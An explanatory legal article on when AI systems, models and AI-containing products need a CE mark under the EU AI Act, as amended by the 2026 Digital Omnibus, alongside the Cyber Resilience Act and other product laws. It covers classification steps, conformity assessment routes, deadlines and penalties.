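# Does every AI system need a CE mark under the EU AI Act?

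## The claim, and what a CE mark means

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the older system of CE marking, manufacturers put the letters "CE" on toys, machines, electrical goods and many other products to declare that the products meet EU law. A recurring claim is that every AI system on the EU market must carry a CE mark. Some versions of the claim refer to every "AI product" or every "AI model" instead.

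None of these versions is right. The AI Act requires the mark only for high-risk AI systems. These are roughly the systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act never requires the mark for a general-purpose AI model, the kind that developers use to build chatbots and many other systems. As of December 2026, no system needs the mark under this Act yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start of the duty to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

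A product with AI in it may still need a CE mark today under a different law. A talking doll, for example, needs one because it is a toy, whatever software makes it talk. Whether a product needs a CE mark therefore depends on every law that might apply to it, not only the AI Act.

### What the mark declares

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) sets out the principles common to all CE marking. Article 2 defines the mark as the manufacturer's indication that a product conforms to the "harmonisation legislation" providing for the mark. Harmonisation legislation is EU law that sets the same conditions for selling a kind of product in every EU country. Under Article 30, only the manufacturer, or a representative in the EU who holds the manufacturer's written mandate, may affix the mark. The mark may be affixed only to products for which a specific EU law provides it, and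 whoever affixes it takes responsibility for the product's conformity with all the applicable requirements of that law. The AI Act builds on these principles in its own provision on the mark, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 48* and refers to Article 30 of the regulation.

Legally, "manufacturer" includes a company that has somebody else design or make a product and sells it under its own name.

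A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product after working out which laws apply, checking the product against them, compiling technical documentation and signing an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets the relevant requirements. *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's general handbook on product law, calls the mark "the visible consequence of a whole process". The mark is usually not a certificate from an authority. According to *CE marking*, an official European Union guide for businesses, no central EU body gives permission to use the mark, and there is no fee for affixing it. The testing behind it can be expensive.

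For many products, the manufacturer's own checks are enough. For others, typically riskier ones, a notified body must take part. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Under an intermediate arrangement, the assessment is done by an accredited unit inside the manufacturer's company that is separate from design, production and sales. A notified body may issue its own certificate, but the European Commission stresses that the manufacturer affixes the mark on "his sole responsibility", whether or not a third party took part.

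A number after the letters "CE" identifies a notified body. If there is no number, a notified body may still have been involved, because under the general rules a body that examined only the design, not the production, leaves no number on the product.

The Commission's Blue Guide calls the CE mark "a key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) calls the system "not watertight" and warns that the mark is not a quality label. It reports that an average of 800 products a year under the CE system had to be taken off the European market because they were neither safe nor healthy. The declaration of conformity also covers a product only as it was when it went on the market, so it may no longer hold if a customer or third party later alters the product.

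In return, the manufacturer gets access to the whole single market. States in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) may not restrict the sale of a CE-marked product unless they have evidence that it breaks the rules. A manufacturer in Korea gets the same treatment as one in Germany, and the mark does not show where a product comes from.

Nathalie Smuha (2025), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, describes the AI Act as "a product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, which helps explain why the Act uses a mark best known from physical goods. Smuha explains that the EU feared differing national AI laws would split its market, so it chose common requirements for the whole Union. The legislators give similar reasoning in *Recital 129*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They say that high-risk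 systems should bear the mark so that they can move freely, and that member states should not create unjustified obstacles for systems that comply and bear it. If a high-risk system exists only in digital form, the mark is digital too.

### One mark, many laws

The AI Act uses the same CE mark as the other EU laws that require CE marking, which cover dozens of product types. When several of these laws apply to one product, the manufacturer must satisfy all of them before affixing the mark, and the mark indicates conformity with all of them. Article 48 of the AI Act repeats this rule for high-risk systems that also come under other CE-marking laws.

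Toys, machinery and medical devices are all on the European Union's list of products that can need the mark, and radio equipment has its own CE-marking law as well. AI turns up in each of these:

- A doll that chats with a child over Wi-Fi is a toy, and it is radio equipment too.
- A smart speaker with a voice assistant is radio equipment.
- Software that looks for tumours in scans can be a medical device, even though it is nothing but software.
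- A robot arm that recognises parts through a camera is machinery.

All of these products can need a CE mark now, and would even without the AI Act. So a CE mark on an AI gadget in a shop in December 2026 is not evidence that anyone has assessed the gadget against the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the manufacturer affixed the mark under the other laws.

Within these families, exceptions that do not carry the CE mark include custom-made medical devices, devices for clinical investigations and partly completed machinery. Some products outside the CE system have their own mark, such as the ship's wheel on marine equipment. Consumer goods not covered by any CE marking law must still meet general product safety rules, which require no mark.

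### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements" and also uses the CE mark. Its Article 29, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 27 - 34)*, refers to the same Article 30 of the 2008 regulation. The Act will extend the mark to many ordinary programs that have never had one, including AI programs that the AI Act barely regulates.

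A product with digital elements is any software or hardware product, together with its "remote data processing solutions", whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Nearly all modern software has such a connection. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes official guidance that standalone software, such as apps, can be covered.

Online services are harder to classify. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's latest guidance, says the Cyber Resilience Act covers software only if users download, install or otherwise receive it to run on their own side. Software that runs on the supplier's servers and that users only access remotely regularly falls outside the Act. For cloud services, including software as a service, the Act's explanatory recitals point to a separate cybersecurity law, Directive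 (EU) 2022/2555.

But a server can come into scope as part of a product. Remote data processing counts when two things are true: the manufacturer designed and developed the software for it (or had this done under its responsibility), and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The recitals give the example of a mobile app that needs an interface or database from the manufacturer's own service. Applied to AI products, the definition seems to give these results:

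- A chatbot that people use only through a web browser is outside the Cyber Resilience Act.
- An AI photo editor that people install, and that goes online for updates, is inside.
- A phone app whose assistant runs on the developer's own servers is inside, and so is the server software that the assistant depends on.
- A phone app that sends its questions to another company's model is inside, but the other company's cloud service is not, if that company designed and developed it outside the app maker's responsibility.

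To fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product must also be supplied commercially, which doesn't always mean for a price. An app that costs nothing may still be commercial if its maker uses it as a platform to earn money from other services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. Free and open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise is not commercial. A foundation that supports such software over the long term has lighter duties as an "open-source software steward" and is not allowed to affix the CE mark. The Act also excludes products covered by certain other laws, including the EU's medical device regulations. The tumour-finding software above therefore needs the CE mark under medical device law alone, at least until the AI Act's high-risk rules begin.

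The duty to affix this mark has not started either. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first of the AI Act's high-risk dates. The European Commission's announcement of 27 July 2026, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, confirms that date and presents non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples. Manufacturers' only current duty is to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, which they have had to do since 11 September 2026. So the statement that "most apps will need a CE mark from December 2027" may well be true, but the reason would be the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies whether or not an app contains AI.

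### How the AI Act sorts AI

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to a program that falls outside this definition, even if it is marketed as AI. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk for AI systems in its answers to common questions about the Act.

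| Class | Examples | What the Act does | CE mark under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Certain kinds of social scoring; scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases; inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans them | No, since a mark cannot make them lawful |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | Tools that filter job applications, judge creditworthiness or evaluate students; some AI medical software | Imposes requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security, with a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market | Yes, once the rules start to apply |
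| Systems with transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots; generators of deepfakes | Requires that people know they are dealing with a machine, or that AI made the content | No |
| All other systems | Any system that fits none of the classes above | Imposes no obligations specific to the class; voluntary codes of conduct are open to providers | No |

The last class is the largest, as the Commission has always expected. The claim that every AI system needs the mark is wrong because that rule covers only one of the four classes.

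A system can belong to more than one class. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants can be high-risk and also have transparency duties. In that case, it needs the mark because it ranks applicants, not because it talks to them. A system's intended purpose determines its class, so two products that use the same technology can be in different classes.

General-purpose AI models fall under a separate chapter of the Act, Chapter V, which does not require a CE mark. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further pieces, such as a user interface. Developers of these models must document them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the risk that a model could help in large-scale cyberattacks.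 The "AI model" version of the claim is therefore the furthest from the law, because a model by itself is not an AI system.

Duties under the Act also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. In an example from the European Commission's general questions and answers on the Act, a company that develops a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses the tool to sift applicants is a deployer. The provider must affix the CE mark, as a manufacturer must for a toy. The bank has other duties, such as following the instructions for use and assigning a competent person to oversee the system, but it does not have to mark a tool that it bought and uses as intended.

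## How to decide whether an AI system needs the mark

The AI Act attaches the mark to high-risk AI systems (Article 48) and makes the provider responsible for affixing it (Article 16). Anyone deciding about a particular system therefore has to work out whether it is high-risk and who its provider is. It is easiest to ask in this order:

1. Is it an AI system, or only a model (Article 3)? A model on its own never needs the mark.
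2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and does the product law require an outside assessment (Article 6(1) and Annex I)? If so, it is high-risk. It needs the mark under the AI Act if the product law is in Section A of Annex I, but not if it is in Section B.
3. Does its intended purpose match a use that Annex III lists (Article 6(2))? If not, and the product route does not apply either, it needs no mark.
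4. If it is high-risk only because of Annex III, does an exemption apply (Article 6(3))? If so, it needs no mark.
5. Has another company rebranded, modified or repurposed it (Article 25)? That company may now be the provider, and so the one that must affix the mark.

The most detailed official help is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), a long set of explanations and examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats the guidelines as a strong sign of how the Commission will assess systems.

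The guidelines are also still a draft. According to the European Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The draft is older than the July amendments to the Act, and where the two differ, the Act prevails.

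### Is it an AI system or only a model?

Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, treats a model as only a component of an AI system, however its developer supplies it, including through a software library, a download, a physical copy or an API. An API is an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model.

The definitions of "conformity assessment" and "CE marking" alone rule out a CE mark for a model, because both refer to AI systems and neither mentions models. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives their current wording. "Conformity assessment" means demonstrating that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. "CE marking" is the provider's indication that an AI system meets those requirements and any other EU law that provides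 for the mark.

Providers of general-purpose AI models have their own duties instead. Besides the copyright policy and the summary of training content, Article 53 requires them to:

- write technical documentation, covering matters such as how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.

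Developers of free and open-source models can skip both of these unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

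None of this involves a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity or a CE mark. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for models and points providers to a code of practice, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

A company that offers its own model as a chatbot is the provider of both a model and an AI system. It keeps its duties for the model and also has to answer the remaining questions for the chatbot.

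### Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one?

Under Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body, usually a notified body, checks the product.

Section A of Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. A system that is high-risk because of one of these laws must also meet the AI Act's requirements and needs the mark. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and some other products. Article 2(2) exempts these products from nearly all of the AI Act, including Article 48.

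The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026 to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. One of the Commission's examples of a safety component is a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near. Such a system can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but any CE mark on the machine now comes from the Machinery Regulation alone. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

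The July amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component", because the European Parliament and Council thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new Article 3(14), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose.

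Article 6(1a) excludes AI from the high-risk class if it only helps users, improves performance, makes a service more efficient, automates tasks, adds convenience or checks quality, in ways that have nothing to do with safety. Article 6(1b) removes that exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety, even if the manufacturer describes the function as a convenience.

The European Commission illustrates the difference with gas heating. AI that makes combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. AI that plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component if a fault would mean only a cold room or a higher bill. These examples predate the amendments, but Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) lead to the same results.

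Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the condition if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This should keep many Wi-Fi and Bluetooth gadgets out of the high-risk class.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Commission's draft still treats an outside assessment as "required" when a manufacturer can avoid it in this way, and under recital 15 of the new Toy Safety Regulation, the same applies to toys. So an AI toy can be high-risk, and need the mark under the AI Act, even if no notified body examines it.

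### Does the intended purpose match a listed use?

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it lists particular uses, and only those count, so an AI system used in a school or a human resources department isn't necessarily high-risk. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under Article 7.

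The European Commission describes uses on both sides of the line in its draft:

| Area | Listed use | Use that is not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Grading tests that count towards a final mark | Correcting a learner's mistakes in a language app that leads to no recognised certificate |
| Education | Watching for cheating during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism after students hand it in |
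| Essential services | Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Judging whether a company is creditworthy from its accounts |
| Biometrics | Searching CCTV footage for people whose faces are in a database | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | Detecting money laundering for an accounting firm that must do so by law |

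Whether a system matches a listed use depends on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (Article 3(12)). Having a person take the final decision doesn't change the system's classification, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. Splitting a system into modules doesn't change it either. If several AI tools together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would treat them as one system, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that work together.

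General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The European Commission proposes treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. This broad reading of "intended purpose" could cover assistants whose providers never considered their use in exams or credit scoring.

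Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so the legislators clearly expected some to stay outside the high-risk class. The draft also allows this, but only if the provider clearly excludes the listed uses in all its materials.

### Does an exemption apply?

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that match a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. It applies only to Annex III, never to the product route. A system has to meet just one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates with examples like these:

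- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as an exam paper with unclear wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. An example is a tool that flags a teacher's unusual marks for someone to investigate.
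- It prepares for an assessment, for example by showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions.

The Commission wants these conditions interpreted narrowly. Scoring or ranking files goes beyond a procedural task, and recommending an outcome in a particular case goes beyond a preparatory one.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions, which might qualify for the exemption because it detects patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

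Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies for the exemption. Under Article 6(4), they must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market, including why it does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database. The July amendments shortened the registration form but kept both duties. An exempt system needs no conformity assessment or CE mark, so a system can be in the database without having or needing the mark. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

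### Has someone else become the provider?

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
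- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for.

Under Article 25(3), the manufacturer of a Section A product is the provider of the product's AI safety component if it sells the AI with the product under its own name.

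The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. Since the July amendments, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company that fails to cooperate can face a fine. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

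### Seven cases

A spam filter does not need the mark, even if a school or an employer uses it. It can be an AI system, but filtering unwanted email is not a listed use, and an ordinary filter is not a safety component of a regulated product.

A customer-service chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds doesn't need the mark, but it does come under the transparency duties in Article 50. It would need the mark if it also took on a task listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether a bank's customers are creditworthy (point 5(b)).

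A CV-screening tool will need the mark once the rules apply. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications, and *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview page on the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that such tools may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. A tool that scores candidates is unlikely to be exempt, because it evaluates them as individuals and so almost certainly profiles them. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt, since the Commission exempts a similar tool for university admissions.

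Diagnostic software that needs a notified body under medical device law also needs the mark under the AI Act. The software is itself the regulated product, so it doesn't matter whether it is a safety component, and the Article 6(3) exemption is not available. Manufacturers can generally assess software in the lowest medical device class themselves, so that software is not high-risk through the product route.

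A convenience feature in a household appliance, such as a washing machine that chooses its own programme, normally needs no mark under the AI Act, though the appliance may need one under other laws. The European Commission expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators, televisions and thermostats not to count as a safety component. It is more cautious about smart door locks and child locks, where a fault could endanger someone. Even an AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the law covering the product also requires an outside assessment.

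A language model sold through an API needs no mark, however capable it is. Its developer must meet the duties in Article 53, and also those in Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. If a customer uses the model to build and sell a CV-screening tool, the customer is the tool's provider and must affix the mark. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the customer needs to comply.

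The last case is a general chatbot that a university sets up to propose grades for final exams. Suppose the chatbot's maker had clearly excluded this use, so the chatbot was not high-risk before. Point 3(b) of Annex III lists exam grading as a high-risk use, and Article 25(1) makes the university the provider, even if it never changes the code. The university must carry out the conformity assessment and affix the CE mark. This could be difficult because a maker that ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to hand over its documentation.

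Small changes to the facts can change the answer. If the chatbot only comments on practice essays, and its comments don't affect the final grade, it is not high-risk. If its maker had advertised it for every purpose, including grading, it would be high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft. The maker would then be the provider and the university only a deployer. It is less clear whether a single teacher changes the system's intended purpose by pasting exam answers into a chatbot without any decision by the university. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

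## What a provider must do before affixing the mark, and by when

Suppose a software company develops a CV-screening tool and plans to sell it to employers under its own name in early 2028. Annex III lists this use, so the tool will be high-risk and the company will be its provider. *Article 16*, as reproduced on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out twelve duties for providers of high-risk systems. Affixing the CE mark is one of them, and most of the work comes before it.

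### The steps for a CV-screening tool

The company starts with the tool itself, which has to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. For CV screening, these mean roughly the following:

- Risk management (Article 9): the company looks for ways the tool could harm applicants, such as ranking women below equally qualified men, and reduces those risks for as long as the tool is in use.
- Data (Article 10): the data for training and testing the tool must be relevant and representative enough for the job.
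- Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12): the company describes how the tool works and how it was tested, and the tool automatically records events. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on providers* that companies must keep the logs for at least six months.
- Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14): employers must be able to understand the rankings and override them.
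- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the tool must perform consistently and resist attacks.

The company also needs a quality management system (Article 17), with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. The July amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form for the technical documentation. If the tool also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's cybersecurity requirements can satisfy those in Article 15.

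The provider must then complete a conformity assessment. For a CV-screening tool, the provider does this itself under the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to check that the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after launch match the documentation.

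The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity (Article 47), taking responsibility for the tool's compliance. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, the declaration must be in writing and machine-readable, and the provider must keep it for ten years. If other EU laws also require a declaration for the same system, one document covers them all.

The company can now affix the mark. Under Article 48, a system supplied digitally must have a digital CE mark that users can easily reach through the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. The company could put it on the tool's login screen, for example. On a physical system, the mark must be visible, legible and indelible. If the system itself is unsuitable for marking, the mark must go on the packaging or accompanying documents.

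Before launch, the company must also register itself and the tool in the EU database (Article 49). Registration is not approval and does not replace the mark. Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure register them nationally instead. Systems that are high-risk only through the product route need no registration under this article.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if the current customer keeps using it. Extending the tool from ranking applicants to choosing employees for promotion would change its intended purpose, so the company would have to assess it again. If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

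### High-risk does not always mean outside certification

Many people assume that an independent body must certify every high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 43* shows otherwise. Its wording for products is out of date, but the rules for Annex III systems have not changed. With the July amendments, there are three routes:

| System | Who carries out the assessment? | Notified body's number after the mark? |
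|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider, through internal control | No |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | Only if a notified body was responsible |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law's own procedure requires | Only if a notified body was responsible |

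Article 43(2) requires the CV-screening company to use internal control, so a notified body's number on such a tool cannot come from an assessment under the AI Act. The company can pay a consultant to check its work, but the consultant's certificate does not replace the company's own assessment. The Commission can later bring notified bodies into this route, but it must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

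The assessment route for biometric systems (those used for remote identification, emotion recognition or categorising people by their biometric data) depends on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications". Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. If neither is available, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority does this assessment instead.

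If a provider builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose AI model, the new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment of that system before launch. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

For products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For example, the tumour-finding software mentioned earlier would go through medical device assessment, and the notified body would also examine its risk management, data and human oversight. The same procedure applies even if the product also matches a use in Annex III.

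Even here, an outside assessment isn't always required. Where a product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, Article 43(3) lets the manufacturer use that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus on AI states that putting high-risk AI in a product does not automatically require a notified body.

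If a notified body is responsible for the assessment under Article 43, its number must follow the mark. The body affixes the number itself or instructs the provider to do so. Under the European Commission's text of Article 48, the number must also appear in any promotional material that says the system meets the requirements for CE marking.

The AI requirements for products may become lighter. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a Section A law gives equivalent or better protection, and it must adopt rules specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), stresses that there is no relief until the Commission adopts these rules. Article 16 is not on the list, so the Commission cannot use this power to remove the duty to affix the mark, but it could reduce what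 a provider must do before affixing it.

### A critique of the product route

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that relying on other product laws causes problems for both classification and assessment. Under the product route, AI is high-risk only if the relevant product law requires outside assessment, and they think this takes too little account of risks specific to AI. For instance, the AI in a product that its maker may assess alone could still be biased or unpredictable, but it would not be high-risk through this route.

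They also question whether various existing procedures are suitable for assessing AI. Most of the Section A laws use versions of eight standard modules, labelled A to H, that EU legislators designed for products in general. The medical device laws have their own procedures. A procedure that works well for a gas boiler may not help an assessor much with a flawed training dataset.

All four authors work at the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of assessment bodies, so they know the system well but have a professional interest in how it develops. The journal accepted their article in March 2026, before the Digital Omnibus on AI became law. The amended Article 43(3) now expressly includes the provider's quality management system in the product assessment, which may help with the second problem but does little about the first, because classification still depends on the product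 laws.

### Standards and notified bodies are running late

Harmonised standards help even a company that assesses its own system, because it is presumed to comply if it follows them. Without them, our CV-screening company can still use internal control, but it has to work out for itself how to show that its data is representative enough or its logs detailed enough.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls technical standards a major difficulty and one reason for the postponement. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (July 2026) reported that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development. The Commission must now also request standards that let companies comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own *Conformity assessment guideline*.

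The European Parliament and Council also blame late national preparations, including work on the conformity assessment framework. A notified body normally needs a designation under the AI Act before it can assess high-risk systems. To speed this up, bodies that already work under a Section A law can use a single application where that law provides for one. Some of them can also assess AI products before they are designated under the AI Act, if authorities have already checked that they meet certain requirements, including independence and competence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028.

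It isn't clear how long this temporary arrangement lasts. Recital 18 of the Digital Omnibus on AI describes it as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end about six months before the product rules begin. Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for the application. White & Case describes the arrangement as covering bodies waiting for designation, which would make more sense in practice.

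### When the duty starts

Article 113 of the AI Act, as amended, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, including the CV-screening tool;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I.

The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support, but the legislators chose fixed dates instead. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that these dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. This could delay a biometrics company's launch, because without standards or common specifications it would need an assessment by a notified body, and there might be no designated body with the capacity to complete it in time.

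Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement in Article 113 covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 43, 47, 48 and 49 are in Section 5, so the postponement does not cover them. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives the later dates for Article 16, but its page for Article 48 gives 2 August 2026 as the date the CE marking rules came into force. Someone who reads only the Article 48 page could conclude that high-risk systems already need the mark.

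The more convincing reading is that providers do not have to affix the mark yet. Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. The requirements checked in the conformity assessment are in Section 2, and the provider's duty to affix the mark is in Section 3. All of these are postponed, so although Article 48 formally applies, there are no high-risk systems for it to apply to yet. Article 48(3) requires a visible mark only for high-risk systems.

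There is little legal commentary on this point. A working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the Omnibus was still a proposal, supports the reading on the grounds that Article 6 does not apply until Section 1 does. SRD Rechtsanwälte and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both describe the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3, without discussing the effect on Article 48. FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), from Luxembourg's industry federation, lists conformity assessments among the postponed duties. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

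### Systems already on the market

Some high-risk systems can lawfully go without a mark even after these dates. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. So if our company launched its CV-screening tool in November 2027 instead of early 2028, it could keep selling the tool without a conformity assessment or a mark.

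The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that the exception depends on the date of the first unit of a given "type and model". If the company lawfully sold one copy before the deadline, it can sell identical copies afterwards. This is easy to apply to a physical machine, but harder to apply to online software that changes every week. Under recital 177 of the AI Act, a "significant change" is equivalent to a substantial modification, so routine bug fixes should not end the exception, but replacing the model that ranks the applicants might well do so.

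The exception is temporary for systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A recruitment tool made for city councils would need the mark by then, while an identical tool made only for private employers might never need it. Separate rules cover AI components of certain large EU databases, such as those for visas and border control. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for components in place before 2 August 2027.

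The bans in Article 5 apply to old and new systems alike.

### A missing mark and a mark that no law provides for

Once the rules apply, a provider breaks Article 16 if it leaves the mark off a high-risk system that needs one. Under Article 83, this is "formal non-compliance", as is a missing declaration, registration or set of technical documentation. The market surveillance authority must first require the provider to fix the problem, and can set a deadline. If the provider doesn't, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or ban sales of the system, or to have it withdrawn or recalled.

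The provider can also be fined. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum for most breaches by companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. Giving authorities or notified bodies misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. National rules can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

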